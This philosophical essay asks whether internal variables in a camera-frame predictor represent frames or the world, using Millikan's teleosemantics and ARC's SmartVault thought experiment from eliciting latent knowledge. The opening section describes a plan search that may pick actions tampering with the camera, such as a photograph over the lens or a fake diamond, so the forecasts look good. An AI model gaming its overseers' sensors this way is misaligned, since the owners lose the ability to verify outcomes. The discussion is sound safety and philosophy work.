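# Do Networks Trained to Predict Camera Frames Represent Frames or Diamonds? Consumer-Based Theories of Content Applied to Predictors

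## The camera, the diamond and the question

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind. They try to explain why a state of a brain, or of anything else, is about one thing and not another by looking at what the state, or the machinery around it, is for. Philosophers developed these theories using frogs, bees and bacteria as examples. A neural network that only predicts what a camera will show is a harder case. Such a network may contain a number that goes up when a diamond is in front of the camera, and it is not obvious whether that number is about the diamond or only about the pictures.

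*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an AI safety report for the Alignment Research Center, describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so the owner watches the room through a camera and leaves the rest to an AI system. The core of that system is the predictor, a network that takes in the camera's past frames (individual images) and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs probabilities for the frames that would follow. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict those ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences, and the vault carries out one whose predicted video rates well.

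Many plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so the person can judge them only by the forecast video. The video looks good if a plan locks the thief out and keeps the diamond on its pedestal, but it looks just as good if the plan swaps the diamond for a fake or fixes a photograph of the pedestal in front of the lens. The ratings therefore do not favour the first plan over the other two, and if a photograph is easier to arrange than a defence, the search may well select the photograph. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install them but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently elaborate plan might get round them all.

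### What goes into the loss

Training pushes down a single quantity, the loss. In its simplest form it takes one line:

$$L = -\log p(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, \text{action})$$

Here *before* stands for the frames already seen, *action* for the planned actions, and *after* for the frames that actually followed. The loss, using natural logarithms, is about 0.11 if the predictor gave those frames a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave them 0.01. Whole videos get far smaller probabilities, but the loss is calculated the same way.

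The diamond, the thief, the pedestal and the condition of the lens enter the formula only through their effect on the frames. If somebody had replaced the diamond with a perfect glass copy before the first day of filming, and every recorded frame and action had come out the same, then every loss and every weight update would have been the same too. Given the same random numbers at initialization and during training, the finished network would be identical to the original.

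Christiano and colleagues also give a more concrete design, a variational autoencoder. In this design the network first produces a vector of numbers *z* and then makes its forecast from *z* alone. Training works on a standard lower bound:

$$\log p(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, \text{action}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log p(\text{after} \mid z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\|\, p(z \mid \text{before}, \text{action})\right)$$

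where *q* is a distribution over *z* that takes the actual outcome into account as well. The first term on the right is larger when one can recover the frames from *z*. The KL term measures how far apart two distributions are, so it penalises the gap between the *z* expected beforehand and the *z* that fits what happened. If some internal variable follows the diamond, it is presumably a function of *z*. But the ingredients have not changed: frames, actions and the network's own numbers.

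The diamond can still be relevant to the network. To predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues infer that the predictor "knows" about the tampering (the quotation marks are theirs). Their practical aim is to extract this knowledge through a reporter, a second output trained to answer human questions.

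In their main test case, they assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities. One node might stand for whether the diamond is in the room, another for the voltage on a wire. This is reasonable in a thought experiment, where the people who invent a node can stipulate what it means, but a trained network comes without labels. In discussing interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, they ask how researchers should decide which interpretations are correct. They expect the decision to rest on consistency checks and on judgments about structure that nobody can yet fully define. Those would be ways to find out which interpretation is correct. Philosophers have worked for decades on the separate question of what *makes* an interpretation correct, known as the problem of mental content.

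### Content and error

The content of a state is what it represents, and so the condition under which the state is correct. A belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days and false on others. On a bright, frosty morning that belief is true, but a belief that today is hot would be false. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, which discusses the possibility of error at length. If nothing would count as the state being wrong, it makes little sense to say it is ever right. Many philosophers therefore hold that a state genuinely represents a condition only if it can misrepresent, which means it can occur when that condition does not hold.

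The same entry gives an everyday example. Someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The state in the person's head, which philosophers write as CAT, is aimed at the paper on this occasion, but its content is *cat*. The paper is not a cat, so the state misrepresents it.

One of the simplest theories of content says that a state represents whatever causes it. Cats cause CAT, but the blowing paper has just caused it too, so its content becomes *cat or crumpled paper*. The thing in the street is a cat or crumpled paper, so CAT is no longer mistaken. The theory rules out every other mistake in the same way, because whatever causes a false alarm becomes part of the content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous in the 1980s as the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a state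 that would have to mean *dog or blow to the head*, because both can cause it. Cummins mentions a converse problem in *Covariance II*, which is that some cats never cause a CAT.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (Wentworth and Petersen, 2025) extends the problem to neural networks. Suppose an image network has a pattern of activity for horses, and a picture of a cow at night sets it off. Most methods for interpreting networks identify what a pattern correlates with, which here is *horse, or cow at night*. A researcher may conclude that the pattern has a mixed meaning when it actually means *horse* and the network misclassified the picture. The same confusion can arise with the SmartVault. A variable there might go high for diamonds, glass copies and photographs over the lens. If its content is everything it correlates with, then it is not in error when a copy or a photograph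 sets it off.

A dial on a dashboard means whatever the engineers take it to mean. Not every state can get its meaning this way, because the engineers' own thoughts about diamonds need content too, and if a further act of interpretation has to supply it, a regress begins, as Papineau points out in *Teleosemantics*. Part of the dispute is whether a predictor's variables get their meaning from the engineers, as the dial does, or have it without an interpreter.

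### Pumping and thumping

Hearts regularly pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping is the heart's function, while the noise is a by-product, even though doctors find it useful. The usual explanation of this difference appeals to history rather than to a designer. Earlier hearts circulated blood, which helped keep animals alive, and that is why hearts exist today. The noise didn't contribute in this way. In general, a part's selected function is the effect that explains why parts of that kind persisted or multiplied.

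A body part can keep such a function even when it can't perform it. A damaged pineal gland may be unable to secrete melatonin, but that is still its function, which is why we can call the gland damaged and not merely different. A part can also lose a function over time. An emu's wings descend from limbs that evolved for flight, but no recent selection has favoured them for flying, so on most accounts flying is no longer their function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have proposed that functions can also come from learning, conditioning and selection among neural structures, as well as from selection over generations of animals, but they haven't agreed on where to draw the line.

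This supplies a standard that present behaviour can fail to meet, which the simple causal theory lacked. If CAT's function is to occur when cats are present, then it malfunctioned when the crumpled paper triggered it, and its content doesn't include the paper. All teleosemantic theories use some version of this idea. They differ over what has the relevant function, and Ruth Millikan, their best-known proponent, emphasised the mechanisms that use a state.

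Wentworth and Petersen suggest a parallel step for networks, which is to ask what training optimised a pattern of activity for, and not only what the pattern does. Wentworth is not convinced that this is the right approach to misrepresentation, only that it is an approach, which correlation is not. Petersen also briefly raises a worry. When a language model writes that the earth is flat, people call it wrong by their own standard, but by the model's standard it seems to be doing a good job of predicting the next piece of text. The same worry applies to the SmartVault's predictor, which predicts frames instead of text.

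### Near the sensor and far from it

Light from the diamond passes through the lens and falls on a sensor. The sensor's readings become pixel values, which make up a frame. The frame goes into the network and changes its internal variables. Philosophers call the links in this chain that are near the sensor proximal, which here include the light at the lens, the pixels and the frame. They call links further out in the world, such as the diamond, distal.

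Animal perception involves the same sort of chain. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, asks why a thought about a cow means *there's a cow* and not *there's a cow-shaped retinal impression*, when the animal notices the cow by way of the retinal impression. Appealing to selected functions does not remove the difficulty. A toad has brain cells that respond to worms, and on one leading theory they are about worms because the toad's visual machinery has the function of activating them when worms are present. But the machinery does this by activating them when worm-shaped impressions fall on the retina, so it has that function too. (Philosophers also argue over whether the cells mean *worm*, *snack* or *small elongated thing moving lengthwise*. That argument assumes the cells are about the external object, and the corresponding argument about the vault, over *diamond*, *gem*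 or *valuable object*, can be left for later.) People's thoughts plainly do have distal content. Someone who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, and this action is directed at the chair rather than at a pattern of retinal firings.

The choice between near and far content determines what counts as an error. Certain marine bacteria carry tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment they need. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, they follow it upwards and die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Fred Dretske wondered whether this was a case of error in nature. It was if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but not if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. The history of selection fits both descriptions, since the magnets led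 the bacteria to the sediment by following the field.

A photograph over the vault's lens plays the same role as the bar magnet, but here the proximal candidate for the variable's content is a future frame, the one that the loss compares with the forecast. That frame cannot have caused the variable's present value. The two are connected through the room, which produced the past frames and will produce the next one after the planned actions have altered it. Those past frames and planned actions together shape the variable.

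Suppose researchers find an internal variable *d* in the predictor. Throughout the training footage, *d* is high both when the diamond is on the pedestal and when the next frame will show a diamond, because the two almost always occur together. Does *d* represent the diamond or the frame?

Testing *d* on a tampered camera will not settle whether it represents the frame or the diamond. Suppose the diamond is gone, but a photograph covers the lens, so the next frame will show a diamond. A high *d* would be correct if it represents the frame and mistaken if it represents the diamond, and the reverse is true of a low *d*. Both readings are compatible with both results because a representation can be wrong. One reader who replied to Wentworth and Petersen proposed counting a state as mistaken only when it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. By that test,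 a high *d* is not mistaken as long as the photograph stays up, but becomes so once the plan includes taking it down.

The weights do not settle the question either. The network that learned from footage of the glass copy has the same weights as the one that learned from footage of the diamond but a different history, and teleosemanticists generally accept that two physically identical systems can differ in what their states represent. So the diamond could still be part of the content even though it does not appear in the loss. What fact about *d*, in its history or in how the rest of the network uses it, would make one of the two answers right?

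## Millikan's account: content is what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan's answer draws on both history and use. She first published it in a book in 1984 and has revised it several times since. On her view, every representation is a message that passes from a producer, the mechanism that makes it, to a consumer, the mechanism that uses it. Producer and consumer can be separate animals or parts of the same animal, but natural selection or individual learning must have fitted them to work together. To find the content of a message, one starts with the consumer and works backwards:

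1. Find the consumer. It takes the state as input and does something in response.
2. Find the consumer's selected function.
3. Look at the past occasions when earlier consumers performed that function by responding to such states.
4. Work out what the states had to correspond to on those occasions for the response to succeed. That condition is the content.

These steps involve causes, effects and past selection, and none requires anyone to interpret the state. The theory therefore avoids the regress that would arise if every meaning needed an interpreter.

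Beavers are one of Millikan's standard examples. A beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers nearby dive for cover. The consumers are the other beavers. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, identifies the consumer more exactly as the mechanism inside each beaver that responds to the splash. That mechanism exists today because diving helped earlier beavers escape. Diving helped only when there was danger, and otherwise wasted time and energy. So the splash represents danger. It doesn't represent a tail hitting the water, although a tail hits the water every time, because a beaver gains nothing by hiding from another beaver's tail. If a nervous beaver slaps the water at a falling branch, the splash misrepresents, because there is no danger.

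When an animal has several signals, we can distinguish their contents by the responses they produce. Artiga's *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* gives the example of meerkats, which have different alarm calls for mammalian predators, snakes and birds, and respond differently to each. One call represents a snake because the response to it helped earlier meerkats escape from snakes.

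Millikan treats signals like these as members of a family, with one rule that pairs each member with its condition. She calls it a mapping rule. A splash at a certain time and place corresponds to danger at that time and place. The dance of the honeybee has a richer rule. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and waggles along a short line, and other bees then fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* give the rule as follows:

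$$(x^\circ \text{ from the vertical},\; y \text{ cm long}) \;\mapsto\; (\text{nectar } x^\circ \text{ from the sun},\; k \times y \text{ cm away})$$

Both angles are measured clockwise, and biologists have to find the constant *k* by experiment. Because the rule is general, a dance at an angle that no bee has used before still has content.

### Succeeding in the Normal way

Suppose a dance represents nectar 100 metres away, 30 degrees clockwise from the sun, and there is none there. A bee that follows the dance may still find other nectar on the way, and so do what she evolved to do even though the dance was wrong. She can therefore succeed without a match between the dance and the nectar, but not in the way that earlier bees generally succeeded.

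Millikan marks this idea by writing "Normal" with a capital N. She defines a Normal explanation as "a preponderant explanation for those historical cases where a proper function was performed". "Proper function" is her term for a selected function. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) presents her definition of the term as a theoretical one, not an account of how people ordinarily use "function".

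Normal conditions in this sense can be very rare. A sperm cell performs its function only if there is an ovum to fertilise, so the presence of an ovum is a Normal condition, though hardly any sperm ever meet one. Similarly, most tail splashes could be false alarms and the splash would still represent danger, as long as diving helped often enough to preserve the response. Millikan therefore disagrees with theorists who hold that a signal must be reliable to represent anything.

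Normal explanations also come in different degrees of detail, and this turns out to matter a great deal. Artiga takes the heart as an example. The least detailed explanation of how hearts have circulated blood mentions an oxygen supply, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses. A more detailed one covers where the impulses and the oxygen come from. A complete one would have to include the fact that gravity stayed constant. Only the least detailed explanation fixes content. In Artiga's definition, a state *R* represents a condition *S* if two things are true:

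- *R* passes between a producer and a consumer that have the right selected functions.
- *S* has to appear in the least detailed Normal explanation of how the consumer performed its function.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a convenient name for *S*, the Normal mapping condition.

### The frog's snap

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. The producer and the consumer are both parts of the frog. Its visual system produces an internal state, which triggers the prey-catching system that works the tongue. Frogs have prey-catching systems because these systems fed earlier frogs when the state coincided with food. So the state represents, roughly, *frog food here now*. If an experimenter flicks a dark pellet past the frog, the frog snaps at it, and the state is in error because the pellet isn't food.

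The frog's representation might mean *small dark moving thing* rather than *food*. The pellet is small, dark and moving, so on that reading the frog made no mistake. Jerry Fodor argued that the frog's history could not determine which reading is correct. He imagined a place where all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, moving things. A frog there that snaps at flies also snaps at small, dark, moving things, and it benefits equally under either description.

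The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, which is why a heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound. The frog is harder, as Karen Neander pointed out, because both properties helped to cause its success. The frog got its food by snapping at small, dark, moving things. She compared this with an imaginary population of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and became healthier. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for every effect in that chain, so asking only what selection favoured it for does not single out one effect.

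Millikan's procedure picks out a single content because it starts from the consumer's success. The fly's smallness, darkness and movement help explain why the frog's visual system went into the state. The tongue then goes out, and whether the frog gets fed depends on whether there is food within reach. Millikan's theory requires a causal explanation of this success, so she rejects the statistical explanation that most small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond are flies. Flies nourish frogs because they are edible, whatever their colour.

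Other philosophers have proposed compromises. Nicholas Agar suggested *small, dark, moving frog food*, which includes every property that contributed to selection. Manolo Martínez preferred the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together, roughly *fly*. Artiga defends a related answer in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. On all of these accounts, the frog represents the thing it snaps at, not the image of that thing on its retina.

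### Magnets and oxygen

The problem of deciding whether a state represents the fly or its image is called the distality problem. Its classic statement is Fred Dretske's 1986 discussion of magnetic bacteria, which he used to test his own theory that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He supposed that the bacteria could detect oxygen-free water only through the local magnetic field, so selection for indicating the water was also selection for indicating the field. The same problem arises whenever an animal senses a distant thing by way of a nearer one, as with the toad's worm cells.

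Giving the bacteria a second detector would not help. If they could also sense the light growing dimmer as they go down, their state could still indicate a proximal condition, namely *magnetic north or dim light*. A third detector would add another item to the list. Dretske's own solution relied on creatures that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing.

Real magnetic bacteria are a little more complicated than Dretske's. In the laboratory, those from the Northern Hemisphere swim towards magnetic north in response to high oxygen levels, according to *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), a news report on the discovery of some that swim south. *Anomalous Magnetic Orientations of Magnetosome Chains in a Magnetotactic Bacterium* reports that they usually head for the boundary between water with oxygen and water without it. Their magnets make this boundary easier to find, because they only have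 to search along a line instead of in three dimensions. These details change what the bacteria need, but they don't remove Dretske's difficulty.

Millikan's supporters think that looking at consumers removes it. In the bacterium, the consumer is the machinery that drives the cell the way the magnets have turned it. That machinery persisted because it took earlier bacteria to water in which they could live, which required the magnets to pull towards that water. Magnetic north was of no use to them in itself. *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on Millikan's 1989 paper "Biosemantics", explains that on her view the magnets direct the bacteria away from oxygen, not towards north. A bar magnet that draws them upwards therefore makes the state false.

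The same reasoning applies to the red-backed salamander, which forages less when it detects certain odours in the water, usually produced by predators, especially garter snakes. Artiga concludes that the salamander's internal state represents a predator, although the mechanism that produces it is sensitive only to the odour. Eating less benefited the salamander only when a predator was nearby.

If this is right, the frog's state also has distal content, because neither retinal images nor the light that forms them can feed a frog.

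### What else the frog needed

It is hard to keep the retinal image out of the content. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, a solution to the distality problem has to exclude the nearer links as well as include the food. Food is no use to a frog that can't detect it, and a frog normally detects its prey only when light bounces off the prey and forms an image on the retina. The light and the image were also present on the past occasions that count, so the account has to explain why they don't belong in the Normal explanation, and therefore in the content.

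A defender of Millikan can answer by appealing to the least detailed explanation. For the heart, that explanation includes regular electrical impulses but not their source. For the prey-catching system, it includes the fact that food was present when the state occurred, but not why the two coincided. The light and the image explain why, so they belong to a more detailed explanation that also covers the work of the visual system.

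Two imaginary cases support this answer. In the first, the state occurs by chance in total darkness while a fly is within range. The frog puts out its tongue and eats the fly, although there was no image on its retina. In the second, a projector casts a perfect image of a fly onto the retina when no fly is there, and the frog puts out its tongue but catches nothing. So once the state has occurred, whether the frog eats depends on whether there is food within range, not on whether there was an image.

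However, this answer depends on a boundary between the producer and the consumer. A critic could treat the frog's eye, brain and tongue as one mechanism for getting food. That mechanism's success did depend on light, and it would be difficult to explain how it worked without mentioning light. The frog's anatomy gives some reason to separate the visual system from the tongue muscles, but the boundary may be less clear in other cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan sometimes describes the producer and consumer of an inner state as different parts of a system, and sometimes as the same system before and after the state occurs.

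A similar worry is that the frog's state might represent *food, with enough oxygen and normal gravity*, since the frogs that caught flies also needed air to breathe and gravity of about the usual strength. The usual reply on Millikan's behalf is that content must vary with the representation. Food is sometimes present and sometimes not, and it matters to the frog that its state changes accordingly. Oxygen and gravity are present whether or not the state occurs, so they are background conditions and not part of what it represents.

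Millikan has never stated this reply outright, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but a basis for it appears in her 2004 book, which says that "variations in the world must correspond to variations in the sign". The reply excludes oxygen and gravity because they don't vary with the frog's state. It doesn't exclude the light and the retinal image, which usually vary with that state more closely than the food does. To exclude those, Millikan's defenders still need the boundary between producer and consumer.

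A third difficulty is that snapping at food doesn't always help the frog survive. An infected fly might kill it, and so might a crow standing nearby. Snapping helped earlier frogs survive only when the fly was healthy and there was no crow. Neander argued that the theory must then give the state an absurdly specific content, something like *food that is not infected, with no crow standing by*.

Millikan replies that the frog's state could have this content only if its producer, the visual system, had the function of producing states that matched such a specific condition. For that, the visual system would need to be sensitive to something at the retina that carried information about infections and crows, but nothing there does. A healthy fly and an infected one, for example, look the same to a frog.

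How far this helps depends on what carrying information requires. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's definition, a signal carries information about a condition if it makes that condition more likely. If most flies in the pond are healthy, a small dark moving shape makes it more likely that healthy food is present, so by this definition the retina does carry information about healthy food. Millikan needs a stricter notion, on which the signal has to distinguish healthy food from infected food. But a strict notion might exclude too much, because the frog's retina does not distinguish food from pellets either, and treating pellets as food was supposed to be a mistake. Millikan could reply that flies are common in ponds and flying pellets are not, but it is debatable whether that difference is enough.

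The reply also changes the theory somewhat. In 1989 Millikan held that how a representation is produced is irrelevant to its content. In her later work, she gives producers a larger role and rejects the label "consumer theory". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether her answer about infected flies departs from the original account. But the consumer's success is central in both versions.

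### The kimu

Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show that a theory based on the consumer's success can assign the wrong content. The kimu were once entirely colour-blind. Then a mutation gave some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. They enjoy being in state B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill, where they can see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The kimu on the hill escape them, and the mutation spreads solely for this reason.

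Under Millikan's procedure, state B represents the absence of snorf, because climbing the hill benefited earlier kimu by taking them where there were no snorf. It also follows that nothing in a kimu's brain represents red, since the colour of the sunrise did nothing to protect them. Pietroski, however, thinks it is obvious that B represents red and that the kimu climb because they like looking at red things.

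Pietroski found this hard to believe. Today's kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of them. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run to it. That behaviour looks like a search for red, not an attempt to avoid predators.

Millikan accepts that B represents something like *fewer snorf this way*, and that the kimu who run to the flag are making a terrible mistake. She argues that the property a state represents need not be the property that causes it. A tortoise can think there is food in a certain direction, even though it can't see that something is nutritious. If content could include only visible properties, no animal's perception could represent food as food.

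Carolyn Price defends the same reading on the grounds that it makes better sense of the kimu's behaviour. She argues that wanting to avoid predators is a better reason to climb a hill every morning than wanting to see something red. But people climb hills to watch the sunrise, and that seems reason enough. Pietroski can also explain the flag more easily, since on his account the kimu run to it because it is red and they like red. Price can say that they mistake it for a sign of safety, but only by attributing to them a belief about snorf that they show no other evidence of having.

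It is also doubtful that contents always have to make behaviour reasonable. Scientists who study vision want to explain how an animal recognises things, and on most theories the animal represents surface features first and deeper properties afterwards. Neander and Peter Schulte have objected that Millikan's theory skips the first stage and attributes only the deeper property. On Neander's own theory, a state's content depends instead on what causes the producer to make it, so the kimu represents *red* and the frog represents *something small, dark and moving*.

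Millikan's tortoise makes a fair point against requiring every content to be a cause. It doesn't show that the kimu have no representation of red, and Pietroski's intuition that they do seems stronger than Millikan's reply. Still, separating causes from contents helps when the content lies in the future. As Millikan has pointed out, no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow. On a purely causal theory, a predictor's variable could not represent the next camera frame, because that frame hasn't happened yet. On Millikan's theory it could, if the variable's consumers needed it to match that frame in order to succeed.

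### Where the benefit lies

The kimu show that the theory can assign content far beyond anything the animal detects. It does so because the benefit, escape from the snorf, also lies in the outside world. The frog's state represents something in the pond for the same reason. The frog benefits from snapping only if it gets food into its mouth, and an image on its retina can't replace the food. The procedure doesn't favour distant conditions in their own right.

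A different kind of selection would therefore give a different result. Suppose a breeder feeds a colony of frogs from a bowl, so none of them needs to snap to eat. A probe records the pattern on each frog's retina, and the breeder keeps only the frogs that snap when a certain pattern appears, without checking whether a fly, a pellet or a projector produced it. After many generations, the frogs' tongue mechanism has a new selected function, which earlier mechanisms performed successfully when the state matched the pattern. By Millikan's procedure, the state now represents the pattern on the retina, even if real flies produced every pattern the probe recorded.

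## What in a trained network could be a consumer with a function

The breeder changes the function of the frogs' tongue mechanism by letting some frogs reproduce and not others. Training a predictor involves no reproduction. There is one network with one set of weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each unit affects the units after it, and training changes those numbers in place. The standard method is gradient descent. As *The New Associationism* (2026) explains, it makes many small adjustments to the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss, and the backpropagation algorithm works out that direction for all the weights at once. If $s$ is the current set of weights and $\eta$ a small step size, each adjustment is

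$$s \;\to\; s - \eta \nabla L$$

Training a network isn't natural selection, because sets of weights don't leave offspring or compete with other sets that exist at the same time. If only natural selection can confer functions, the parts of a predictor have none, and Millikan's procedure stops at its second step, which is to identify the consumer's selected function.

### Functions without offspring

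In the usual case, Millikan requires copying. Hearts qualify because each is a copy of earlier ones. People copy trained networks too, and a company that trains ten and distributes the best one has carried out a small selection process of the kind she describes. But gradient descent, not the choice among ten finished networks, explains why a particular unit in the best one responds as it does.

Her 1989 definition also has a second clause, which fits training better. A thing can get its function from the device that made it, if the device performs its own function by making such things. If a chameleon turns a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before, the new shade still has the function of hiding the animal, because the colour-changing mechanism produces shades to hide it. Similarly, if the training program has the function of reducing prediction error, and does so by producing weights,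 then the weights have that function too. That still leaves the question of where the training program got its function, which was probably from the engineers who wrote it.

Other philosophers do not require copying. In *Functions and Populations*, Garson (2024) holds that a trait's function can be an activity that caused it to last longer than its rivals in a population. Neurons have no offspring, but some outlast others because of their shape or connections, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them new functions. He thinks a piercing cry also gains a function when an infant learns that it brings the father more reliably than a quiet one.

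Critics of this view object that soft rocks on a beach wear away while hard ones remain, yet nobody would say that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson replies by defining a population more strictly, so that its members must affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Ordinarily, one rock's hardness doesn't affect how long another rock lasts.

Whether gradient descent meets this condition depends on what the members of the population are. Whole sets of weights don't qualify, since there is only ever one, but patterns of weights within the network are more promising. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes the random initial weights as a supply of variation, and gradient descent as strengthening the patterns that reduce error and weakening the others.

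These patterns also affect one another, which makes them more like competing neurons than rocks on a beach. Suppose a network predicts the brightness of one pixel by adding the contributions of two patterns, $w_a + w_b$. The correct value is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Each update adds $\eta(1 - w_a - w_b)$ to $w_a$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and both contributions at zero, $w_a$ grows by 0.1. If *b* already contributes 0.9, $w_a$ grows by only 0.01, because *b* has already removed most of the error.

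Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, describes a selection process that doesn't require a population. It requires only a system whose features vary, states that differ in how long they last, and enough continuity that each state lasts about as long as the one before. One example is a combination lock with 23 letter wheels, each of which stops turning once it shows the right letter. At one try a second, the lock reaches a target phrase in about ten minutes, while guessing the whole phrase afresh each time would take about $10^{25}$ years. Arthur argues that gradient descent also qualifies, because weights change quickly when far from the optimum and slowly when close to it.

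One objection is that mutations are random, while gradient descent adjusts the weights in a direction that reduces the loss. Arthur answers that breeders also bias the variation in their animals, and offers the application to networks mostly to stimulate ideas. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also think the difference doesn't matter for teleosemantics, because both processes optimise something and so let us distinguish normal from abnormal pursuit of a goal.

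They seem to be right about randomness. A part has a function if it is there because of what it does, and backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. But persistence alone is too weak a test. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If one of these gets stuck at zero for every input, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so plain gradient descent never changes them again. The unit persists as well as any other part of the network, but it does nothing. Garson's theory gives it no function, because nothing it does explains why it persists.

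Nicholas Shea's theory of functions applies more directly to a predictor. It requires a system to produce an outcome robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. It also requires the outcome to have been stabilised by a process such as learning from feedback. A good predictor makes accurate forecasts from many videos and plans, and the loss provides the feedback. So gradient descent appears to confer functions according to Shea's theory, probably according to Garson's, and according to Millikan's if the training program already has a function.

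Shea also accepts deliberate design as a source of functions. The first corkscrew had the function of pulling corks because somebody made it for that. The SmartVault's engineers built the predictor to help guard a diamond, so the design's purpose, unlike the loss, involved the diamond from the start. However, nobody designed the variable *d*, which developed during training after the engineers had chosen the loss, the data and the general layout of the network. Their intentions may give a function to the system as a whole and to the forecast on the screen, but it's much less clear that they give one to a part nobody had thought of.

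Garson raises the more general problem that explaining the content of mental states by functions that depend on such states would be circular. This matters less for an artefact than for a brain, because one could explain the engineers' thoughts by evolution and learning, then use those thoughts to explain the artefact. But in that case *d* would mean something only in the way that a dial on a dashboard does.

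All the accounts that rely on selection or feedback also seem to imply that an exact duplicate without the right history has states with no content, a consequence many people dislike. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses this through Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person, formed by chance. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so nothing in him has a selected function. Likewise, if someone filled a file with random numbers that happened to match the predictor's weights exactly, the new network would make the same forecasts, but on these accounts its *d* would represent nothing.

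### Four candidates for the consumer

The nearest consumer of *d* is the next layer, which combines it with many other numbers and passes on the results. If training does confer functions, this layer's function is to help later layers produce a good forecast, and it has no target of its own. Backpropagation starts from a single error at the output and calculates how much each layer contributed to it, so we can judge whether a middle layer has succeeded only by looking at the output.

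The next layer is also a producer for the layer after it. The difference between a frog's eyes and its tongue muscles gave some reason to draw the line between producer and consumer in one particular place. In a network with a hundred similar layers, the line could go after any of them.

It is also hard to say when such a layer first becomes a consumer. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) accepts teleosemantics as a theory of what states represent in a system that already uses them, but objects to using it to explain how a system first came to represent anything, because selected use presupposes the kind of organisation whose origin needs explaining. In an untrained network, the second layer responds to the first, but neither has a function yet. The question about *d* doesn't depend on solving this problem, because by late in training a layer has already helped to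 reduce the loss many times by responding to *d*, as Millikan's third step requires.

There must actually have been such occasions, though. A researcher may find that *d* correlates with the diamond's presence even if the rest of the network doesn't use *d*. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match between inner states and the world grounds content only if the system exploits it to succeed at some task. Rats, for instance, have brain cells that respond to particular places, and the connections between these cells match the layout of those places. On several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal, so a rat whose connections didn't fit the layout would tend to choose worse routes.

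Williams adds that a state may match one thing only because it matches another, and that the second match may be the one that explains the system's success. This is a serious possibility for *d*, which matches both the diamond and the coming frame throughout training.

The output head, the last part of the network, turns internal activity into probabilities for the next frame. Of the four candidates, it has the best claim to be a consumer in Millikan's sense. It is a distinct mechanism, and training has fitted it to the part that supplies its input. In the variational autoencoder, the output head is the decoder, which makes the forecast from *z* alone, so there is a natural boundary between the part that produces *z* and the part that uses it. The decoder's job is to give a high probability to the frame that actually comes, so that probability is an exact measure of its success.

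The search that picks the vault's plans is outside the network. Its choices move the vault's doors and other machinery, so it acts on the world as the frog's tongue does. One might hope its success depends on the diamond.

As things stand, the search doesn't make *d* represent the diamond, because it rewards forecasts that look good. The engineers wrote the search to protect the diamond, so one can say that it fails if it picks the plan with the photograph, but this failure changes neither the search nor the predictor. The search uses only the forecast frames, so *d* affects it only through those frames. And in the basic design, the predictor's weights don't depend on whether the chosen plans turned out well, so training has not fitted producer and consumer to each other as Millikan requires.

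Other systems connect prediction and action more closely. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robot models that learn from images, language, the state of the robot's body and sequences of actions. They argue that some of these models' internal states became stable because they help the robot choose actions that bring about certain results in the world. If so, the consumer's success depends on distal conditions. But whether it does depends on how the model is trained. A model trained only to imitate recorded movements for putting a cup on a shelf gets a low loss for matching the recording, whether or not the cup ends up on the shelf.

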